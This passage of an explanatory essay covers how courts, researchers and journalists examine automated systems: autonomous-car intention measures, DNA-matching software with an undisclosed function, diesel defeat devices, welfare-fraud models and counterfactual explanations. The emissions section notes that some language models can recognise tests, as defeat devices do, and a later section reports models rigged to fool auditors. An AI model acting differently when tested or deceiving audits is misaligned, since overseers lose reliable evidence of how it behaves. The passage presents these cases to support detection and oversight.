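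The method needs a Markov decision process, which is a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of what happens next. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. A probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of a collision under the car's own policy (P), under the policy most likely to cause one (P<sub>max</sub>) and under the policy least likely to (P<sub>min</sub>). Two measures follow:

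scope of agency = P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>

intention quotient = (P − P<sub>min</sub>) / (P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>)

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road. A car trying to hit her would succeed with probability 0.9, the most careful car would hit her with probability 0.1, and the actual car's probability is 0.7. The actual car's scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. On sheet ice, even the most careful car might hit her with probability 0.8. If the actual car's probability were then 0.88, its quotient would rise slightly to 0.8, but its scope would be only 0.1, so the quotient would be weak evidence of its purpose.

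For a sequence of situations, the method averages the scope and takes a weighted average of the quotient, with more weight on moments when the car had more influence. If the average scope is at least 0.5, Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. They treat all other results as inconclusive.

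In one experiment, a simulated car hit a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck blocked the view and the road was slippery. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18 because the car could do little to change the outcome. The result was therefore inconclusive.

The method then generated similar scenarios, five at a time. It varied how slippery the road was and where, how cautiously the pedestrian behaved, and whether the truck was there. These are the averages over the real event and the added scenarios:

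| Scenarios, including the real one | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

After 21 scenarios and about five minutes of computing, the method found evidence of intentional behaviour. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compared this car with two others. One reached a quotient of 0.14 after 26 scenarios, which is clear evidence against intention. The other was still at 0.53 after 100 scenarios, when the search stopped without a conclusion.

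The first car's scope in the real crash was still 0.18 at the end. The average rose because the car had more influence in the scenarios that the method added. The result is therefore evidence that this car tends to drive towards pedestrians when it could avoid them. A court may also need to know whether the car could have avoided this particular crash, which the result doesn't show.

The quotient also depends on which other policies the examiner allows for comparison. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because a car that crawls along an empty road is not a realistic standard of care. If including such cars lowered the smallest possible risk in the first example above from 0.1 to 0, the car's quotient would rise from 0.75 to 0.78 with no change in its driving. The choice of comparison is partly a decision about how carefully a car ought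 to drive, so the examiner should have to defend it.

A high quotient also may not distinguish a car that is trying to hit the pedestrian from one that is only trying to drive fast. If driving fast is the surest way to hit her, the second car will score close to the maximum. The added scenarios can separate the two if some of them require a car to slow down and wait in order to hit her, which the second car would do badly.

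Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to offer only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because the method doesn't establish what the car believed. A car that failed to detect the pedestrian behind the truck could score high without intending to hit her. The method also needs an accurate model of the surroundings, which often doesn't exist. Even the simple crossing required about 120,000 states. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), keeps both measures and again uses them to analyse intention after a harm has occurred.

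### Whether the code and logs are authentic

soid doesn't need a model of the surroundings, but it does assume that the examiner has the program that was running at the time of the crash and an accurate log of its inputs. Judson and colleagues write that while a human witness can lie, "the car cannot". That is true of the solver's answers about the program it receives. But a maker could hand over a different version or edit the log, and a program could contain a defeat device, which makes it behave differently when it detects a test.

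Judson and colleagues suggest tamper-resistant logging and cryptographic proofs of what the program computed. The commitments from the visa lottery would also help. If the maker had to publish a commitment to each software version before installing it, the examiner could check that she had received the right one. Judson and colleagues say a factual query could even become a zero-knowledge proof, so that a maker could prove that, given the logged inputs, its secret program decided to move.

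soid also assumes that the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same decision. A program that picks a random number could enter the junction on one run and wait on the next. If the log includes the random number, the examiner can treat it as another input and vary it like the turn signal. If the log doesn't include it, she can't confirm why the car moved on that occasion, although she could still ask whether it might have moved.

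Like the aircraft agent's beliefs, the log records only what the car's software treated as true. In soid's queries, the red car's exact position and signal are given, but a real car has to infer them from camera images and other sensor data. Cars usually do this with deep neural networks, which soid can't yet analyse. If the blue car's software had misclassified a reflection as a turn signal, the log would still contain "right", and only other evidence, such as a witness or another car's camera, could reveal the mistake.

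## Undisclosed functions in DNA-matching software and diesel engines

soid answers only the questions that an examiner thinks to ask. In the next two cases, outsiders didn't know what to ask. A New York crime laboratory's DNA program sometimes discarded part of the evidence, and the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars changed how the engine ran once it had ruled out an emissions test. Experts worked out both functions by examining the code.

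### How a DNA program weighs a match

A swab from a gun or door handle may hold DNA from several people. Such mixtures are often too complex for an analyst to interpret unaided, so laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to calculate how strongly a mixture points to a particular person. New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed one such program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017.

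FST compares DNA at 15 places in the genome, called loci. At each locus, a person has two genetic variants, or alleles, one from each parent. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, explain that the program expresses its result as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence, if the defendant contributed) / P(evidence, if the defendant did not)

A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution and a ratio below 1 supports the defence. The laboratory described 1 to 10 as "limited" support, 10 to 100 as "moderate", 100 to 1,000 as "strong" and anything higher as "very strong". Because allele frequencies differ between populations, FST calculated the ratio for four populations and reported the lowest.

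The program multiplies the ratios for the separate loci, so a single locus can change the outcome. Suppose 14 loci give a combined ratio of 40, but the defendant has an allele at the fifteenth that is missing from the mixture, which gives a ratio of 0.01. The combined ratio for all 15 is 0.4, slightly in his favour. Without the fifteenth locus it would be 40, which is moderate support for the prosecution.

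### The step that dropped evidence

For more than five years, the laboratory refused to let defence experts review FST's code, even under a protective order restricting who could see and discuss it. In July 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni found in *U.S. v. Johnson* that the code was relevant to a hearing on whether the DNA evidence was admissible, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. The laboratory had to hand over the code, and the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams reviewed it for the defence.

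Adams found a function named `CheckFrequencyForRemoval`. At each locus, it added up the frequencies of the alleles in the evidence. If the sum reached 97% in any of the four populations, the program left that locus out of the calculation and didn't mention this in its report. The laboratory had described a different method in sworn testimony and in peer-reviewed articles.

The function seems to have been a workaround for frequencies that sometimes added up to more than 100%, which should never happen. The cause was perhaps contamination or the minimum frequency that FST assigned to rare alleles. The laboratory took FST offline soon after its launch in April 2011 and brought the modified version back in June. It did not tell the state commission that had approved the program. An assistant director later said in an affidavit that the change "did not affect the methodology".

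But removing these loci can discard evidence that helps the defence. If the alleles in the evidence account for 97% of those in the population, about 94% of people (0.97 squared) have no other alleles at that locus. In a simple model, a match there is only weak evidence against a suspect, but if the suspect has an allele that is missing from the mixture, that is useful evidence for the defence.

Matthews and colleagues, including Adams, measured the effect by running FST on the laboratory's own validation mixtures, whose contributors were known, with the function switched on and off. The function removed data from 104 of the 439 mixtures. The researchers then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons.

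Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results towards false inclusion, making non-contributors look more like contributors. The counts in their appendix support a weaker conclusion. FST wrongly favoured the prosecution in 23 comparisons with the function and in 23 without it. Five of these errors appeared only with the function, and about as many disappeared because of it. Among the non-contributors whose verbal label changed, 43 results moved towards the prosecution and 73 towards the defence. The skew they describe is in the raw ratios, and about 99% of the non-contributors' results already gave very strong support for exclusion.

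The undisclosed function therefore harmed particular defendants more than it worsened FST's overall error rate. An innocent person whose result had moved from below 1 to above 1 could not have known that the program had dropped helpful data. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the laboratory had set out to disadvantage the defence.

### Access to the code in New Jersey

In April 2017, police in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby and recovered a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the revolver were unsuitable for it. Prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver.

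New Jersey courts had not yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists generally accept the method. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, and the judge refused.

The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) reversed that decision. It held that a defendant facing novel software of this kind may have the source code, test records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order, provided that he shows a "particularized need". To decide whether he has, a judge considers:

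- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert
- how specific the request is
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
- any other relevant facts of the case

The court found that Pickett had met this standard. It reasoned that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, not to hide relevant information from a defendant. It also cited earlier reviews, including one that found significant errors in a breathalyser's code. It said the review of FST had shown the program to be unreliable, a stronger conclusion than the measurements by Matthews and colleagues support.

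Thirteen days later, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information (Cybergenetics, *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration*, 2021). The same day, the maker of STRmix, a competing program, complained that briefs supporting Pickett contained incorrect statements about its software (STRmix, 2021). The appeal ruling had sent the case back to the trial court and left open whether TrueAllele was reliable.

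Courts have continued to admit evidence from such programs. In March 2025, a New Jersey trial judge refused to exclude STRmix results (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2025). *TrueAllele® Admissibility*, Cybergenetics' own list of favourable rulings, includes one from Connecticut in February 2026.

### What a reviewer is allowed to do

Winning access to a program may not be enough to test it. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which TrueAllele's maker first offered the defence a read-only iPad and permitted notes only with pen and paper. A reviewer can't run a program under those conditions, let alone test it on thousands of samples. The defence obtained better terms after lawyers from across the country joined the effort, but most defendants can't afford that much legal help.

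Confidentiality can also keep a discovery from other defendants. Judge Caproni's order barred the parties in *Johnson* from sharing or discussing FST's code. She lifted it in 2017 after a motion by the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code. Matthews and colleagues could do their tests only after that. FST could not process samples in bulk, so they had to write additional software to run it repeatedly.

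### Whether validation studies are enough

Makers and prosecutors argue that nobody needs the source code because a laboratory can run the program on DNA mixtures of known composition and count its mistakes. This argument has some merit. Abebe and colleagues agree that reading the code without running it reveals little about error rates, since a program can perfectly implement a statistical model that is wrong.

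But a validation study applies only to the version tested. The New York laboratory added the function after validating FST, so its study didn't cover the version it used in court. Public commitments to each version, as proposed for the visa lottery, would at least have revealed that the program had changed.

Independence is another problem. A US government review listed eight validation studies of TrueAllele. Perlin co-authored seven, and the eighth thanked him and two of his employees for their guidance.

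Abebe and colleagues also object that the test mixtures may not resemble the one in a particular case. A program that is right for 99% of mixtures and always wrong for the rest is useless to a defendant whose mixture belongs to the 1%. They propose robust adversarial testing, in which the defence chooses both the kinds of mixture to test and the standard of performance. Let A be the program, Q a population of test cases and F the family of such populations that the defence selects. The program passes if:

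check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F

Suppose the mixture in a case has two contributors and 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, and one person contributed two to four times as much as the other. One population of test mixtures might match the amount of DNA, and another the proportions. The program has to pass the test on each population, so good results on easy mixtures can't hide bad results on harder ones. A program that makes two errors on 400 mixtures has an overall error rate of 0.5%, but if both errors are among the 20 mixtures most like the one in the case, its error rate on those 20 is 10%.

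Finding enough data is difficult. An examiner needs about 300 independent tests without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. FST's entire validation set had only 439 mixtures, and few would match the mixture in a defendant's case on several features. Under the proposal, a program fails if there are too few cases to judge it. Abebe and colleagues argue that missing data may itself show that nobody has validated the program sufficiently.

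That is a reasonable answer when the prosecution has to prove guilt, but the defence could then easily make any program fail by asking for ever closer matches. The rules of evidence limit this somewhat by requiring the tests to be relevant. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off but do not say how a court should resolve a dispute over the choices.

Adversarial tests might also have missed FST's undisclosed function, which depended on the combined frequency of the alleles at a locus. A defence expert would have had little reason to vary that frequency without seeing the code. Adams found the function by reading the code, and the researchers needed a running copy to find out how much it affected the results.

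### How an engine recognised its test

Regulators test a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The driver follows a published speed profile. The American FTP-75 test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Publishing the profile makes the test repeatable and fair, but it also lets a manufacturer write software that recognises the test.

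In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device, which weakens emission controls in normal driving. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen admitted using the device, but few technical details were public.

In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the logic without the source code. They obtained firmware, the compiled software that runs the engine's control unit, from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car-tuning enthusiasts. The enthusiasts also traded internal documentation by Bosch, which makes the control unit. Contag and colleagues couldn't be certain the documents were authentic, but confirmed that key parts matched the firmware.

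The documentation refers to the test-detection signal as the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. The signal works as follows:

1. When the engine starts, the software assumes that a test is under way, provided that temperatures and air pressure are within wide limits.
2. It measures the time since the car first exceeded a set speed, and the distance travelled.
3. For each stored test profile, it looks up the shortest and longest distance consistent with that time. If the car is outside this range even once, the software rules out that profile for the rest of the drive.
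4. Once it has ruled out every profile, it switches to different engine settings.

Suppose the limits for a profile after 600 seconds are 4 and 5 kilometres. A car that has travelled 4.5 kilometres by then could still be following that test on the dynamometer, but one that has travelled 6 could not. The software will sometimes mistake an ordinary trip for a test, but then the car just runs cleanly for longer than necessary. The software almost never mistakes a test for an ordinary trip, which could expose the device.

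The device became more elaborate over time. A version from December 2014 stored ten profiles, one of them loose enough to match ten official tests. For the three loosest profiles, the software also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second, which is unnecessary on a dynamometer. California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

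Contag and colleagues found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. Its software had two sets of rules, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving", for cleaning the part that traps nitrogen oxides. The homologation rules could start a cleaning cycle only in the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, roughly the length of a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. The timer may not literally contradict that statement, because it works the same way on the road as in a laboratory.

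### Searching hundreds of firmware images

Contag and colleagues built a tool called CurveDiff to look for Volkswagen's device in other firmware versions. Names and memory addresses differ between firmware images, so the tool looks for a pattern in how the program uses its data. All the images contain a standard function that reads a value from a stored curve. CurveDiff finds every use of this function, then looks for two uses that have the same input but different curves, and whose results are the upper and lower limits for another value. This pattern is a sign of a check on time and distance.

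The tool then extracts the two curves, converts each official test's speeds into distances, and reports a match if the test stays between the curves. It ignores the last 10% of the test because some versions switch modes just before the end.

CurveDiff successfully analysed 924 of 963 images, taking less than two minutes each on average. It found the device in 406 of them, or 44%. In 333 of those, at least one profile was active. The other 73 contained only profiles that the manufacturer had disabled by entering values that no drive could satisfy. In 247 images, the tool confirmed that the signal affected the settings for exhaust gas recirculation, which reduces nitrogen oxides.

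The 44% doesn't show what share of Volkswagen's cars had the device, because the researchers analysed whatever images they could find, including many versions for the same models. Some images with matching curves date from 2016, after the scandal broke, but the curves alone don't show that those cars still polluted more on the road. CurveDiff also recognises only one design, so it would not have found Fiat's timer, which has no curves.

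### What a pass on a known test is worth

The likelihood ratio used for DNA also measures how much a regulator learns when a car passes the official emissions test. Suppose a car without a defeat device passes 95% of the time, and a car with one passes 99% of the time because its software detects the test. The ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.99, or about 0.96, so a pass is no evidence that the car lacks a defeat device. It shows only that the car can meet the limit with the settings its software used during the test.

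Repeating the same test or using more cars doesn't help, because the software recognises the test every time. If the regulator instead uses a drive that the software can't recognise, and cheating cars pass only 5% of the time, the ratio rises to 19. The same reasoning applies to any system that can recognise a test, including some language models.

### Small changes should have small effects

D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, define what it means for software to be clean or "doped". Doped software contains hidden functions that work against its user's interests, such as a defeat device or a feature that locks customers into one maker's products. One way to define a clean program is to require that small departures from the standard test conditions cause only small changes in its output. For emissions, a simplified version is:

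|E(x) − E(s)| ≤ f(d(x, s)) for every standard test s and every other drive x

E is the car's emissions, d measures how much the two drives differ, and f sets how much the emissions may differ for a given d. Suppose d is the largest difference in speed at any moment, and f allows 10 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre for each km/h. A car emits 70 milligrams per kilometre in the official test. A tester then repeats the test, keeping the speed within 5 km/h of the original at every moment. The emissions may change by up to 50 milligrams per kilometre, so a result of 110 would be acceptable, but 600 would violate the requirement.

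The examiner compares two runs and doesn't need to know the correct result for either, as in metamorphic testing of tax software. With white-box access, she can combine two copies of the program into one and use a standard verification tool to check whether their outputs can ever differ too much.

An investigator with black-box access has to drive the car. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer and colleagues, 2023) combines a definition of software doping with probabilistic falsification, a partly random search for inputs that violate a requirement, and applies the method to diesel emission controls. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, offers a seven-step procedure for detecting suspicious controls by testing vehicles. Its white paper *Catching defeat devices* demonstrates the procedure on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

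These tests can miss a device if the variations are too small. Volkswagen's curves leave some room on either side of each test, so a slightly altered drive on the dynamometer might still look like the original. A larger change is more likely to trigger the switch, but the requirement then allows a larger rise in emissions. If the speed differed from the original by 30 km/h, the example above would allow an extra 300 milligrams.

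The examiner also has to decide which differences count. Repeating the official speed profile after the engine has run for 1,600 seconds could expose Fiat's timer, but a warm engine also changes emissions, so she would have to allow for that. A violation may also have a legitimate explanation. US rules, for example, permit some reductions in emission control to protect an engine from damage. The manufacturer should have to provide any such explanation, which the examiner can then check against the code.

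### Comparing people instead of drives

Biewer and colleagues extend the method to high-risk systems that evaluate people. Instead of comparing the emissions from two drives, they compare the scores given to two applicants. If applicants who differ only slightly receive very different scores, the system may be treating one of them unfairly.

The aim is to support the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for such systems. An official who reviews one application at a time can't tell that the system would have scored a nearly identical applicant much higher. An automated search could find such cases, and the official could then judge whether the difference is justified. The person affected usually can't run the search herself. *Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) points out that users have little or no control over software that runs on somebody else's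 computers.

Legal rules make the judgment harder because they often contain deliberate thresholds. Under the benefit law in the first section, a childless applicant with 1,199 euros a month receives the money and one with 1,200 does not. A test for small changes would flag this jump, although the program follows the law. It would also flag a jump at 1,200 euros for a household with one child, where the program is wrong because the law sets the limit at 1,500. The official can tell the two cases apart only by checking the law.

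## Welfare-fraud and credit scores tested by changing the inputs

Outsiders could test Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model by comparing its scores for nearly identical hypothetical people. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city had used the model to give each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score between 0 and 1, and it investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some investigations involved only paperwork, but in others officials visited people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

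An examiner can check a benefit calculation against the statute, but no statute specifies what risk score a person should have. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model learned its scores from past investigations. It consists of 500 decision trees that draw on 315 variables. Each tree is a chain of up to nine yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and the model adds up the numbers and scales the result. An examiner can read a single tree but can't tell from reading all 500 how much a person's age or language affects the score. To find out, the examiner has to change those inputs and see how the score changes.

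### What Rotterdam handed over

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED published their examination of the model in 2023. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe almost two years of requests to governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam released the trained model, along with the source code used to build it, the list of variables and internal evaluations.

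Rotterdam withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent the journalists charts of each variable instead. But the file with the charts also contained the underlying records, without names or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the data. They decided the public interest justified keeping it until publication.

They ran two tests on each variable. The first compared the scores of real groups, such as the men and women in the data. For the second, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and scored both. If gender itself makes no difference, then:

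P(flagged | woman, C = c) = P(flagged | man, C = c)

C stands for all the other characteristics, and "flagged" means scoring above the level that marks the top tenth of the training data. The two tests can give quite different answers:

| Attribute | Comparing real groups | Changing only this attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | almost twice as likely to be flagged | more than 1.5 times as likely |
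| Is a parent | over-represented among the flagged by a factor of almost 1.7 | by a factor of 1.09, with one child |
| Is a woman | average score 0.01 higher | average score almost 0.02 higher; 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |

Being a parent has little effect by itself. Most of the gap between parents and non-parents comes from other characteristics that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. The effect of gender by itself is larger than the gap between women and men, because other characteristics partly offset it.

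Age had the largest effect, and changing it alone could raise the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. When Braun and colleagues changed all the variables about Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

### Building a typical person

The journalists also built typical profiles by changing several attributes in turn. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and turns him into "Sara", a single mother. Anyone ranked above 27,000 on the city's list was at risk of investigation.

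| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man | – | 16,815 |
| Becomes a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

A second profile, "Yusef", is the same man, except that he speaks Arabic instead of Dutch, shares a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and has a caseworker who doubts he will find a job. Together these changes take him to 28,746, though no single change would have put him above 27,000.

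The ranks are approximate because Braun and colleagues didn't have the real list, so they simulated 30,000 scores from the average and spread that the city gave them. How many places a person moves also depends on the starting point and the order of the changes. In a decision tree, the answer to one question determines which questions come next, so a woman's score may depend on her children and a man's on his language skills. Being male can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's.

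The journalists also found faults in how the city prepared the data. The program recorded any caseworker comment as 1 and a blank field as 0, so praise for a recipient's motivation had the same effect as a complaint about it. Half the people had a 0 for native language, and the city didn't know what the 0 meant.

None of this shows whether the model was wrong about women or young people more often than about others. The journalists couldn't check that without knowing which people had broken the rules, and the city refused to tell them. Some groups may really commit more violations, or past investigators may have looked harder at them.

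The training data also gives reason to distrust the scores. It contained 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model had very little evidence for the effect of being young, which was its strongest. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. Random checks found violations in about 21% of cases, so checks guided by the model would find them in roughly 32%. The city suspended the model in 2021 after finding bias it couldn't remove, and later accepted the journalists' overall findings.

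### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for closer investigation. It used only 15 variables and left out gender, nationality and age. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published by Lighthouse Reports in 2025, describes how the newsroom designed tests that the city ran on the real records, returning only totals to protect privacy. This gave the journalists the outcomes they had lacked in Rotterdam, but they had to trust the city's numbers.

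Here are the results of the first version for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth is worse for Dutch ones. No adjustment could have made all four equal for both groups unless the model wrongly flagged no one. The second and third measures count the same people but divide by different totals. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others didn't need investigating. If the same share of each whole group is wrongly flagged, the share of blameless people wrongly flagged must differ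 between the groups.

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and it did the reverse among those that hadn't. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

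In 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, however, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

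The pilot was small, so "inconclusive" is a plausible description of its results on bias. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. The two accounts of false positives are harder to reconcile, and Lighthouse Reports' account is better documented.

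The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the project's manager said they could not "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate. The responsible city official said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased system. Screening went back to the caseworkers, who, according to the city's analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Stopping the model therefore didn't remove the bias, and the city had not systematically tried to correct bias among the caseworkers.

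### Why changing one attribute can mislead

Switching each applicant's nationality in Smart Check would have had no effect, because nationality wasn't an input. As with the lender's gender test in the fourth section, that result would not have ruled out bias through inputs correlated with nationality.

To illustrate the problem, suppose a city uses a model that flags every welfare recipient who hasn't passed a Dutch exam. The city also records where people were born, but the model doesn't use this information. If 40 of 100 recipients born abroad haven't passed the exam, and only two of 100 born in the Netherlands haven't, the model flags 40 people from the first group and two from the second.

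An examiner now makes two copies of the data, one listing everyone as born abroad and the other listing everyone as born in the Netherlands. The exam results are unchanged, so the model flags the same 42 people in both copies. This shows that the model doesn't use birthplace, but she would be wrong to conclude that it treats the two groups alike.

The altered people may also be unrealistic. Suppose the training data contained one Dutch-born person who had lived in the Netherlands for less than five years, a returned emigrant who had committed fraud. The model learned to flag anyone like him. Of the 100 recipients born abroad, ten arrived in the last five years and have already passed the exam. When the examiner changes their birthplace, they become Dutch-born people who have lived in the country for less than five years, and the model flags all ten.

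The model now flags 42 people in the "born abroad" copy and 52 in the "born in the Netherlands" copy. This seems to show a bias against people born in the Netherlands, although among real people the model still flags 40 immigrants and only two locals. The extra ten flags come from a rule that hardly any real person would meet.

Braun and colleagues reduced this problem by changing linked variables together. They found more than 130 dependencies in the Rotterdam data. For example, a person marked as a parent must have at least one child. They acknowledge that some odd combinations may have remained, such as someone over 60 with a young child.

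Leaving correlated information out of a test can also hide an effect. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) measured this on a language model whose input included two fields that correlated with a person's group. When an audit omitted both fields, the two versions of each prompt were identical, so the measured effect was close to zero. The error from omitting the fields was 5.3 times as large as the error from testing on the wrong mix of people, and the standard correction addresses only the second error.

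The choice of test therefore depends on what the examiner wants to know. Changing one attribute shows whether the model responds to it directly. Comparing real groups shows who bears the consequences. Finding out whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another requires the true outcomes.

### Telling people what would have changed the decision

Journalists and city officials ran the tests so far. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose giving the person scored a short statement of what would have led to a different result. Their example is a loan applicant who was refused because she earned £30,000 a year, but would have been accepted if she had earned £45,000.

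A counterfactual explanation doesn't require anyone to understand the model. The lender searches for a small change to the inputs that alters the result, while holding all other variables constant. Wachter and colleagues want the explanation to help people understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They recommend giving several explanations, because the applicant may not be able to make the smallest change.

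Like the tests, the explanation holds everything else constant, but changing one input in real life can change others. Suppose the applicant finds a new job that pays £45,000, but the lender's model also penalises people who have been in their job for less than a year. The lender would refuse her again, even though the explanation was accurate. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing several variables at once, such as income and career, to describe a more realistic alternative.

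The lender also chooses which explanation to give. A rejected applicant might have been accepted with a higher income, or with her actual income if she had lived in the next postcode. Both explanations are true, but only the second would give her a reason to suspect discrimination.

A dishonest developer could go further. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models on loan and crime data. The models looked fair when an auditor generated explanations in the usual way, but after a slight change to the input, the same method found routes to a good result that were up to 20 times easier for one group. Proving that the answer came from the real program, as proposed for the car in the fifth section, would not by itself prevent this, because the model itself is rigged.

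### What EU law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered what people can demand to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The customer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

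The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data in a form she can understand, so a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. But the judgment only covers what a company has to tell people, and doesn't let them test the model with their own inputs.

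### Letting people submit their own inputs

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes "counterfactual interrogation rights", which would let people test an automated decision by changing the inputs. Someone rejected by an algorithm would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and see each one's score, with a confidence interval and a percentile rank, but not the model's inner workings. The organisation would have to keep the version that made the decision, and if it had not, the law would presume in the applicant's favour.

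Any of these results would give her grounds for appeal:

- A change that shouldn't matter turns a refusal into an acceptance, or the reverse.
- It moves her rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves her rank by more than 5 points when she is within 10 points of the cut-off.
- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for words associated with age.

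The organisation would then have to justify the difference. Stewart's example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose application scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and replacing the older technologies on her CV with newer ones raises it to 0.69.

The second change is weak evidence, because an employer may reasonably want someone who knows the newer technologies. The first is stronger but has the same flaw as the tests on welfare data. Maria's CV still mentions 25 years of experience, so the altered applicant would have started work about a decade before graduating. Stewart concedes that people will dispute which changes shouldn't matter, and leaves that decision to whoever hears the appeal.

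The thresholds may also be too easy to meet. Stewart estimates that about 8% of changes would move an applicant by more than 20 percentile points. If the results were independent, someone who tried 15 changes would have a 71% chance of finding at least one such shift, and someone who tried all 50 would have a 98% chance. At the proposed threshold of 15 points, nearly everyone could appeal. Regulators could make this less likely by fixing the list of changes in advance. Stewart wants them to specify a minimum set, but applicants could still add their own changes to it.

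### The 168 cases

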